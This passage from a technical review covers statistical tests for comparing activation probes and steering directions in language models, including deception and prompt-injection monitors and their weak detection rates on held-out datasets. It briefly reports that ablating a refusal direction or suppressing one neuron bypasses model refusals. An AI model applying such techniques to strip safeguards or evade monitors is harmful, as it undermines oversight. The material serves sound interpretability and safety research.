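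More runs on the same datasets don't solve this. *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe* (2026) compares a classifier with a baseline on six datasets, each split at random ten times. To avoid treating the 60 related differences as independent, it tests the average difference for each dataset. All six averages favour the classifier, and both the sign test and the Wilcoxon test give a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six datasets. A t-test gives 0.011, but it assumes the differences are Gaussian.

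In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers with two to five datasets test within each one and check informally whether the results agree. For more than five datasets, they recommend the Wilcoxon test, but warn that it has little power with fewer than ten.

### Items or datasets as the sample

The eight-dataset example treats datasets as the sample. That is appropriate if the researcher wants to know whether A would beat B on a ninth dataset. If the researcher wants to know only whether A would beat B on new examples from these eight, the examples, or *items*, are the sample. The answers can differ greatly. If each dataset has n items, the variance of the average difference is roughly

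τ² / K + σ² / (Kn)

where τ² is the variance of the true difference from one dataset to another and σ² is the variance due to individual items. Collecting more items reduces only the second term. Suppose τ is 0.03, the item error in each dataset is 0.01, and there are eight datasets. The standard error is then 0.0112. Unlimited items would lower it to 0.0106, while eight more datasets would lower it to 0.0079.

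Fomin's malicious-prompt study has a precise item-level result that gives little evidence about new datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the ordinary activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.912 under LODO, compared with 0.838 for a probe on sparse-autoencoder features. With 105,034 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals were only about 0.005 wide and far apart. Yet the activation probe was more accurate on only 8 of the 17 held-out datasets. Its average lead was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 9.6 when the datasets are treated as the sample. About half of that average comes from a single dataset, where it led by 37 points. On Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder probe did better overall.

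David and colleagues report in *Latent Undertow* that accuracy in their 29-dataset test had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. The comparison is rough because the cross-validation result they give in full is an AUROC of 99.80% ± 0.01%, which is a different measure with an even smaller spread. Also, 22 of the datasets have only one class, and accuracy on a single class can be more extreme than on a mixture. But sampling error would be only about 0.013 for a dataset of 1,000 items at 80% accuracy, so most of the spread must come from differences between datasets.

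The uncertainty is greatest at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks in cross-validation. On the seven held-out datasets with both classes, it caught 38.9% on average, even though David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset. The rate ranged from 0.5% on AgentDojo to 93.5% on SafeGuard. If those seven are a fair sample, a 95% t-interval for the average on new datasets is about 4% to 73%.

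In the same results, the most accurate probe overall (multi-head maximum) beat the least accurate (linear last-token) on 22 datasets, lost on 6 and tied on one. A sign test on these counts gives p = 0.004, and a Wilcoxon test gives about 0.02. But a paired t-test on the average lead of 2.7 points gives about 0.6, because the maximum probe lost by 93 points on InjecAgent and 57 on LLMail. The maximum probe therefore seems to win more often, but there is little evidence that its average accuracy across datasets is higher.

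All dataset-level tests assume that the datasets resemble a random sample of those the researcher cares about. Miller makes a similar assumption about items, treating an evaluation's questions as draws from a much larger, unseen population. The assumption is harder to defend for deception datasets, because researchers use whatever is available and several datasets may share one scenario, as the versions of the insider-trading test do.

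### Tests on the items of one dataset

DeLong's test is the usual way to compare the AUROCs of two directions on one dataset. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) had already accounted for the correlation between two AUROCs measured on the same patients, but it assumed Gaussian scores. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson removed that assumption in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (1988).

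The test gives each positive item a value, the share of negative items that it outscores. In the six-answer example from the first section, the three deceptive answers have values of 1, ⅔ and ⅔, which average to the AUROC of 0.78. Each negative item likewise gets the share of positive items that outscore it. The researcher calculates these values for both directions and subtracts B's from A's, item by item. If the differences have variance s²_v over the n₁ positive items and s²_w over the n₀ negative items, then

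z = (AUROC_A − AUROC_B) / √( s²_v / n₁ + s²_w / n₀ )

A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. The formula is an approximation for large samples. It also requires that the items be independent and that the researcher fix the directions before seeing the items.

DeLong's test compares AUROCs over the whole curve, so it can miss a difference in the part of the curve that matters. In *pROC*, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) compared a neurological scale with a blood marker for predicting recovery after a brain haemorrhage. The two did about equally well where the false-alarm rate was at most 10% (p = 0.8), but differed clearly where at least 90% of cases were caught (p = 0.005).

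Robin and colleagues test such a region with a *paired bootstrap*. It draws items at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original. Each item's two scores stay together, and the difference between the methods is recalculated on the new sample. Repeating this gives a standard error or a confidence interval. Their software uses 2,000 repeats by default and keeps the numbers of positives and negatives fixed. The procedure works for almost any measure, including the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate.

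*McNemar's test* applies when each direction has a fixed threshold and so makes a yes-or-no decision on every item. Items on which both directions are right, or both wrong, don't help to separate them. If b items are right only under A and c only under B, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and with few disagreements the researcher can use exact coin-toss probabilities instead. Suppose A is right on 900 of 1,000 items and B on 882, with b = 30 and c = 12. Then χ² is 7.7 and p is about 0.005, whereas an unpaired comparison of 90.0% with 88.2% gives about 0.2.

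For a detector, McNemar's test is more informative when run separately on positives and negatives. *Diagnostic performance of RIPASA versus modified Alvarado score in acute appendicitis* compares two diagnostic scores this way. Their AUROCs differed significantly (DeLong's test, p = 0.030). McNemar's test showed a significant difference in the share of true cases detected (p = 0.0009), but no significant difference in false alarms (p = 1.0).

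| Comparison | Suitable test | What counts as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of two fixed directions on one dataset | DeLong's test | Independent items |
| Decisions at fixed thresholds | McNemar's test | Independent items |
| Other measures, or items in groups | Paired bootstrap | Items, or whole groups |
| Two directions across datasets | Sign-flip or Wilcoxon test | Datasets, at least six |
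| One direction against random ones | Monte Carlo p-value | Random directions |

### P-values from random draws

With 1,000 items, a researcher can't try every combination of signs, and there is no complete list of random directions to compare with a learned one. The solution is to draw m of them at random. If b of the draws score at least as high as the real result, the *Monte Carlo p-value* is

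p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If the real result is no different in kind from the random ones, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties, the chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is exactly (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this and shows that counting the original arrangement as one of the draws gives the same formula.

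Using b/m as the p-value instead gives values that are too low. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a meaningless result would count as significant 9.5% of the time. b/m can also equal zero, which no correction for multiple tests can raise. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of zero. A search over thousands of attention heads or autoencoder features could produce false positives in the same way.

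The number of draws limits how small p can be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 sign flips throughout, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. When only a few distinct rearrangements exist, it treats the test as supporting evidence and relies mainly on an effect size fixed in advance.

Drawing more random directions makes the p-value more precise but adds no test items or datasets. A direction that beats all 999 random directions has p = 0.001, but this p-value only compares it with random directions on one test set. It does not measure how much the result would change on another dataset.

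### Groups of items and shared training data

Items from the same dialogue or template tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent items. If every group has g items and the correlation within groups is ρ, the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 items from 20 templates and a correlation of 0.2 between items from the same template, the effective sample size is only about 93, and the correct standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. In real evaluations, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one for DROP, where reading questions share passages of text, and 1.88 times for MGSM, where mathematics questions are translated into several languages.

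For two directions A and B, Miller's paired standard error for grouped items is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

where dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is its average. The inner sum adds up the items in group c before squaring, so shared errors accumulate instead of averaging out. A bootstrap achieves much the same by drawing whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that each have several paraphrases.

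Permutation tests also depend on what counts as a sample. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) permutes labels across whole tasks, not across the items within them, and refits the probe each time. Florian Braun points out in the study of benchmark contamination that refitting also includes the variation from training the probe, which a bootstrap of finished scores leaves out.

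Cross-validation creates another kind of dependence because the training sets overlap. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold also helps to train the other nine probes. In *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show that this makes the usual variance estimate too small and that confidence intervals can miss the true error much more often than they should.

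Zeng and colleagues found that 204 of 210 biomedical studies in leading journals had ignored this. In their simulations, paired t-tests and Wilcoxon tests on ten-fold cross-validation found a significant difference between two equally good models about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%, because the tests counted every repeat as new evidence. On one of their datasets, DeLong's test had a false-positive rate of 21% with one round of cross-validation and 77% with 30.

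A common remedy, the *corrected resampled t-test*, increases the variance:

t = d̄ / √( s²_d · (1/J + n_test / n_train) )

where J is the total number of folds over all repeats, d̄ and s²_d are the mean and variance of the fold differences, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. For one round of ten folds, the standard error becomes 1.45 times as large. The correction assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of data held out, and in one of two simulation schemes it still gave too many false positives in 44% of ten-fold scenarios.

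Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data in half and cross-validates separately within each half. The two halves share no data, so the researcher can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. SHARP kept the false positive rate near 5% in nearly all scenarios, but each model trains on at most half the data.

Each LODO fold is tested on a different dataset, but the training sets overlap. With 17 datasets, any two folds share 15 of their 16 training datasets, so one misleading dataset can affect almost every fold. Sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests on LODO results are therefore only approximate, and the simulations of random folds don't show how far off they are. Fixing both directions first and then testing them on datasets that weren't used to produce either one, as in the eight-dataset example, avoids this problem, but the conclusion then applies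 only to those two directions and not to the methods that produced them.

### Corrections for many comparisons

A researcher who tests 32 layers at the 0.05 level should expect 1.6 significant results even if no layer contains a signal. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, c. *Holm's method* multiplies the smallest p-value by c, the next by c − 1, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. It limits the chance of any false positive to the same level as Bonferroni and never finds fewer real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05k/c, and counts every result up to that rank as significant.

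Suppose tests on four models give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.040. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni or Holm correction, while all four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey of where a signal might be, but a claim about one particular model needs the stricter Bonferroni or Holm correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of draws or datasets a study needs. With 100 random draws, the smallest Monte Carlo p-value is 1/101, and correcting for three comparisons raises it to 3/101, or about 0.030. No result could then pass a threshold of 0.01, so *SteerCheck* increased its draws from 100 to 320.

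*Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) says that p-values must be corrected when every pair of methods is compared. Five probes make ten pairs, so with eight datasets, even a probe that beats another on all eight has a corrected p-value of 20/256, or 0.078. Correction raises the sign-test p-value for the best and worst probes in *Latent Undertow*, a pair picked after seeing the results, from 0.004 to about 0.04.

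Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict across layers, because neighbouring layers give similar results. Brzezinka repeats the search over layers in every permutation, which accounts for this similarity automatically. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* uses the same approach for one of its measures. Florian Braun avoids the layer correction by specifying a single test statistic in advance, and uses Benjamini–Hochberg only across benchmarks and models.

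### Claims of no difference

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two directions are equally good. With five datasets, a sign-flip test would give such a p-value even if one direction scored 0.3 higher on every one. To support a claim of no difference, a researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, called the *equivalence margin*, and tests whether the true difference lies within it. At the 0.05 level, the 90% confidence interval must fall entirely inside the margin. Pandey set a margin of ±0.05 AUROC for the claim that training against sycophancy had left a probe's transfer unchanged.

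In the eight-dataset example, the 90% interval for A's lead is 0.016 to 0.027. A is therefore significantly better than B, yet the two are equivalent within a margin of 0.05, because a consistent difference can be too small to matter. With a margin of 0.02, we could not claim equivalence.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its margins in advance. It adds a check on the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, where any difference the test reports is a false positive.

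The margin needs to suit the detector's use. In *Latent Undertow*, the typing errors lowered the linear probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% they made the probe miss more than five times as many attacks. With a margin of 0.05 AUROC, the results with and without typing errors would count as equivalent.

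## Why the direction that detects a behaviour may not control it

A direction can detect a behaviour on new datasets and beat its baselines by a significant margin without helping to produce the behaviour, because a probe may use any variable that correlates with it. For deception, that variable could be the model's decision to lie, a consequence of the decision, such as a change in the wording the model is about to use, or a copy of the decision that no later layer uses.

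The mathematics of detecting and steering have little in common. A direction's AUROC, as shown earlier, depends on the class means and the spread of the scores. For steering, take some output y, such as the log-odds of a false answer. Adding a small multiple a of the direction w to the activation changes y by about

Δy ≈ a (g·w)

where g is the gradient, which gives the change in y per unit of change in each entry of the activation. The AUROC does not depend on g, and the steering effect does not depend on the class means. Suppose an activation has two entries that are both 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers, and later layers use only the first, so g = (1, 0). Each entry is a perfect detector, but adding to the second one changes nothing.

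Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish what a model encodes from what it relies on. A model that screens job applications might represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. They produced a similar case in an image model that classifies birds as land birds or water birds. In the training pictures, the background always matched the type of bird, and ordinary training gave an accuracy of 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. Fel and colleagues then penalised the model for changing its output along a direction that represented the background. Three versions of this penalty each raised the worst-case accuracy to at least 93%, yet the original direction still detected the background with an AUROC near 1.

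### Filters and patterns

Even when a probe has found the right variable, its weights may be a poor choice for steering. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using classifiers trained on brain recordings. A channel with a large weight, such as a particular electrode, may not record the mental process, though researchers often assume it does. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who acted on that assumption could cut the wrong tissue.

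In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 records a signal plus a distractor, s + d, and channel 2 records only the distractor, d. A classifier with weights (1, −1) subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 and recovers the signal exactly. It gives both channels weights of equal size, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call these weights a *filter*, which extracts the signal from the data. The *pattern* is how the data change when the signal changes, which here is (1, 0) because only channel 1 changes.

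Steering with the filter means adding (1, −1) to the two channels. This gives s + d + 1 and d − 1, the same readings as if the signal had risen by 2 and the distractor had fallen by 1. The model may need the distractor for something else, so changing it could have side effects. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the signal by 1 and leaves the distractor unchanged.

A filter can even give most of its weight to a channel that does not differ between the classes. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the covariance within each class is

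Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹ times the difference in means, is proportional to (1, 2). Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1 because it helps cancel channel 1's noise. Cancelling this noise raises the AUROC from 0.982 to 0.9995, by the Gaussian formula given earlier for random directions.

Haufe and colleagues show how to recover the pattern a from any filter w:

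a = Cw / var(w·h)

where C is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between that entry of the activation and the score, divided by the variance of the score. Let m be the difference in means and π the share of examples with the behaviour. The total covariance then has one part from the variation within classes and one from the gap between them:

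C = Σ + π(1 − π) mmᵀ

Multiplying C by the Fisher discriminant gives

CΣ⁻¹m = (1 + π(1 − π) mᵀΣ⁻¹m) m

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the Fisher discriminant's pattern is the difference in means. In the example, with classes of equal size, multiplying (1, 2) by C gives (2.67, 0), which correctly leaves out channel 2.

Penalizing large weights brings a classifier's weights closer to the true pattern, but a mismatch remains. Haufe and colleagues measured the correlation between the two in 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. It was 0.44 without a penalty, and 0.65 and 0.76 with two common penalties. Converting the weights into patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. Channels without any signal also repeatedly had large weights, so a weight can be stable across repetitions and still mislead.

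A pattern describes how activations differ between the classes. Some of these differences may be ones that later layers do not use, or may come from surface cues such as the list format in the two-coordinate example. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer the difference in means to a probe's weights for steering, but only an intervention can show whether steering with the difference in means works.

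### A family of directions at equal side effect

In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the difference-in-means direction changed the models' verdicts more than the logistic regression direction did, but part of its advantage may come from how they scaled the directions. They scaled each push to move the average score along its direction by the full gap between the classes. If a direction is at an angle θ to the difference in means m, that push has length |m| cos θ, so a probe at a wider angle gets a shorter push.

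Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by comparing directions at the same level of side effects, which they measure by how much each direction changes the model's predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. Their directions come from the regularised Fisher discriminant (Σ + λI)⁻¹m, which approaches the difference in means as λ grows. They test the difference in means itself and 13 values of λ from τ/1000 to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per entry.

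They tested truthfulness, using true and false answers to a set of trivia questions, and sentiment, using restaurant and shop reviews. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words. The table gives the range of λ that worked best for each purpose. It also gives the steering effect at λ = τ, which is close to the best probe, as a share of the effect of the difference in means. In the last column, the probe and the steering experiment used matching text.

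| Concept | Model | Best λ for detecting | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
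| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model and found the same order in 59 of 60 combinations. They counted the order as the same even if the two ranges overlapped, but the ranges were separate in 55 of the combinations. This is weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be, because neighbouring layers behave alike and the results come from three models and two concepts.

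The exact optimum is much less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on half of the test data had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference in means on the other half. With matched text, the gain was 31% in Qwen and almost zero in the other two models. In Gemma, matching the text cut the effect of the difference in means on truthfulness by about two thirds, so a direction near the best probe then steered better. The results are good evidence that the best detector is usually not the best steering direction, but they don't establish that the difference in means is the best one.

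A simple approximation explains most of the curve. If only the part of a push that lies along m changes the behaviour, then

effect of w / effect of m ≈ (a_w / a_m) · cos(w, m)

where a_w and a_m are the strengths at which the two directions reach the same side effect. Directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with m, and could take a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness in Llama, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.38 at τ and 0.74 at 10τ, and the measured ratios were 0.21 and 0.74. It does worse for Gemma, where it predicts 0.33 at τ and the measured ratio was 0.64, so other parts of the push must matter there.

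Probes and steering directions also transfer between models by different rules. If a second model represents the same variable on a scale ten times as large, a steering step must be ten times as long, but a probe's weight must be a tenth as large. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models on neutral text and applied the appropriate rule to each. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Steering with the transferred differences in means had 44% to 93% of the effect of steering with the target model's own, and this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Imperfect maps may account for some of this loss.

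### Perfect detection of invented names

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a more extreme gap in Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They asked it 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic regression separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

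The difference in means between the two groups also gave perfect detection, but adding it to the activations reduced refusals and increased fabrication. So for this behaviour, the vector we would choose by Haufe's argument had the wrong effect. The two groups of questions differ in the names they mention as well as in whether the model should refuse, and the difference in means includes everything that distinguishes them.

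Galeone and colleagues built two more directions from the model's output weights, which have one row for each possible next token. Adding a token's row to the last activation makes that token more likely. One direction is a second detector, the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones, such as "The". The other is a refusal direction, which contrasts words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". Both detectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines of 0.12 for the word-based detector and −0.06 for the difference in means.

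The word-based cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, which Galeone and colleagues interpret as a weak but consistent link between detecting and refusing. Much of this similarity may come from overlap between the word lists. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but one promotes "It" and the other opposes it. If the rows for different words were unrelated and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

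Despite the low cosine, adding the word-based detector cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and the model refused no real questions. Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detector by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The rotated vector still has a cosine of 0.97 with the original. On a harder set of questions, it raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. They did not try the unrotated detector on the harder questions, so the rotation may have contributed little to the increases. The difference in means is the clearer example of a direction that detects the behaviour without controlling it.

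By contrast, a single direction both detected and changed the output format. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block marks. Subtracting the output weights for these marks from those for an opening brace gave a direction that distinguished wrapped answers from plain ones. Adding the same vector removed the marks every time, and none of 100 random directions did so.

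Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detector and a controlling direction predicts which behaviours are steerable, and concluded that it does not. For format, the difference in means between wrapped and plain answers was nearly at right angles to the vector that controlled the behaviour, as it was for invented entities. The word-based detector and the difference in means both spotted invented entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11, so there is no single detection direction to measure from. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity, although its cosine was only 0.20.

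The cosine between two directions is not enough to show whether they affect the output differently. If g = (1, 1, 0) in the gradient formula, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles but have exactly the same effect. Galeone and colleagues found that a better sign was whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The format direction had an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction had only about 0.7 on invented and real entities. But a researcher can check this only after finding a direction that controls the behaviour.

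### Features within a truth direction

A direction can affect behaviour even when the features most closely aligned with it contribute little. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Their truth direction had an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by alignment with the truth direction and, separately, by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in each ranking shared only 22, though chance would give about two.

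Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features ranked highly only by the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The table compares removing sets of 16 features with removing the whole truth direction.

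| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Despite the paper's title, this probe's direction had a causal effect, since removing it changed 18.1% of answers. The mismatch is between that effect and the features most aligned with the direction. Ranking features by how active they were as well as how aligned they were nearly tripled the number of changed answers, without using gradients. The features in both rankings had a smaller advantage when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, at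 12.2% against 8.5% for probe-only features.

Removing these features did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may therefore contribute to a general preference for the answer "True". The main results also come from one layer of one model.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

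Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B with the directions from their three probing tasks. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour best on new datasets, but the difference in means steered best. On real conversations with high or low stakes, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774, and the difference in means had 0.737. At twice the standard strength, however, the normalised indirect effect was 0.32 for logistic regression and 1.34 for the difference in means. They scaled the directions as Marks and Tegmark did, so logistic regression's shorter steering vectors may explain part of this difference too.

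The pattern was reversed for sycophancy. The difference in means at the last token detected sycophancy best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions, but the direction from an attention probe steered best. However, Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token direction. They steered with a difference in means averaged over the whole reply, which dilutes the effect of the few words that distinguish a sycophantic reply from a candid one. The reversal may therefore come from the pooling method rather than from anything specific to sycophancy.

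The apparent effect of steering also depends on how it is measured. The normalised indirect effect measures how steering changes the model's answer when it is asked whether a transcript shows the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio also had the model write replies under steering, and a second language model rated them from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. On the high-stakes conversations, steering along the difference in means moved the model's judgement by more than the gap between the classes, but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. Ratings for deception on new datasets also changed little. So a direction that changes whether a model calls a transcript deceptive may do little to make the model deceive. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and nobody compared the ratings with human judgements.

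For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. At the standard strength, the difference in means raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4 on the arithmetic questions, but the normalised indirect effect was −0.92. The replies also became much less coherent.

The best layer for detecting a behaviour may also differ from the best layer for steering it. Detection peaked at layer 20 for high stakes and layer 19 for sycophancy, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. One possible reason is that information becomes easiest to read after most of the processing that uses it. For deception, however, the best detection layer was 12, within the best steering range of 11 to 15.

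### Behaviours where the directions coincide

Supporters of the mechanism reading can reply that detection and control do coincide for some behaviours. Refusal is the best-known case. Galeone and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts separated the two groups, and that removing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing. They also cite Kazemi and colleagues (2026), who found a single neuron that detected harmful prompts about as well as a specialised safety model. Suppressing that neuron was enough to bypass refusal in seven models.

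Sadeghi and Becker found a partial match for a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a factual question. They steered the models towards "unknown" and counted how often an inconsistent wrong answer became "I don't know". In Qwen, the share rose by 28 percentage points with the probe's direction and 30 with the difference in means. In Gemma, it rose by 18 points with either. The two directions differed more in Llama, where the share rose by 32 and 44 points respectively.

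These matches may depend on how closely the label follows the model's own next action. In the "unknown" data, the model already declined to answer 68% to 92% of the examples without a correct answer, so the probe had largely learned to predict the behaviour that steering would produce. Harmful prompts are likewise mostly the ones a safety-trained model refuses. The labels for invented entities describe the question rather than the model's action, and Gemma 2 2B usually answered those questions anyway. Even for refusal, the match may not be exact, since Fel and colleagues cite evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

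## Steering and ablation tests, and the controls they need

Steering tests whether pushing the activations along a direction is *sufficient* to change the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the direction is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour stops without it.

Steering and ablation tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two activation entries is high. Raising one entry is enough to cause a refusal, but setting it to zero makes no difference if the other is high. If the model refuses only when both entries are high, setting either to zero prevents the refusal, but raising just one may have no effect.

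Successful steering doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction to produce the behaviour, because strong steering can push activations to values they never have in normal use. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that an intervention can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

### Equal length is not equal dose

The usual control for steering is a random direction. If the learned direction changes the behaviour and random vectors of the same length don't, the effect is unlikely to come from disturbing the model in general. But two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

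A better measure of dose is the side effect on neutral text, which Sadeghi and Becker also held equal. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token and q its probabilities under steering. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Its average over a set of neutral prompts is the side effect κ. For a small push of strength c along a unit vector w,

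κ ≈ ½ c² wᵀFw

where the matrix F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If g is the gradient of the behaviour score, the change in that score at a given side effect is

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (g·w) / √(wᵀFw)

Suppose wᵀFw is 4 for a learned direction and 0.04 for a random one. At a length of 0.2, the learned vector has a side effect of 0.08 and the random one has a side effect of 0.0008, so comparing them at that length tests the random direction at a hundredth of the side effect. To give both a side effect of 0.1, the researcher would need a length of 0.22 for the learned vector and 2.24 for the random one.

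In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan set the steering strength c separately for each direction, learned or random. Without looking at the behaviour scores, they searched for the value of c that gave a side effect between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens of neutral text. The match holds only for that kind of text and that length, so two matched directions could still have different side effects elsewhere.

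### Three families of random directions

Luo, Liang and Xuan tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They computed it as a difference in means and added it to the activations after the prompt, a method known as contrastive activation addition. They measured the model's preference for the candid answer over the sycophantic one in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). The learned vector raised this preference by an average of 4.23 across 128 questions.

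The test compared the learned vector with 320 directions from each of three families. Isotropic directions can point anywhere. High-variance directions lie in the space spanned by the eight directions along which the activations vary most. Sign-randomised directions are built from the same pairs as the learned vector, but with permuted labels.

| Family | 95th percentile of effect | Directions that beat the learned vector | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with learned vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
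|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| High-variance | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The significance threshold, fixed in advance, was 0.01 after Holm correction. The learned vector's effect was significant against the isotropic and high-variance families but not against the sign-randomised one, where the p-value was (1 + 4)/(1 + 320), or 0.016. That p-value would have been significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05.

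The four directions that beat the learned vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to being the same vector. Random flips often produce such near-copies, as the earlier formula for label-permuted directions predicts. A more exact version, where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the learned direction, puts the standard deviation of the cosines at about

A = √(mean of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(mean of |dᵢ|²)

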